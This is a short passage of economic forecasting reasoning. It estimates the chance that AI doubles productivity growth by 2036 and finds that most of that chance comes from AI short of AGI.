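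The 5% covers only one way for the claim to come true. Less capable AI might double productivity growth without matching people at every task, as computers helped to do in the 1990s. If the chance of that is 10% when the stronger AI doesn't arrive by 2032, it adds 0.76 × 0.10, or 7.6%, and brings the total to about 12%. With these inputs, most of the chance of a large economic effect by 2036 comes from AI that falls short of AGI.
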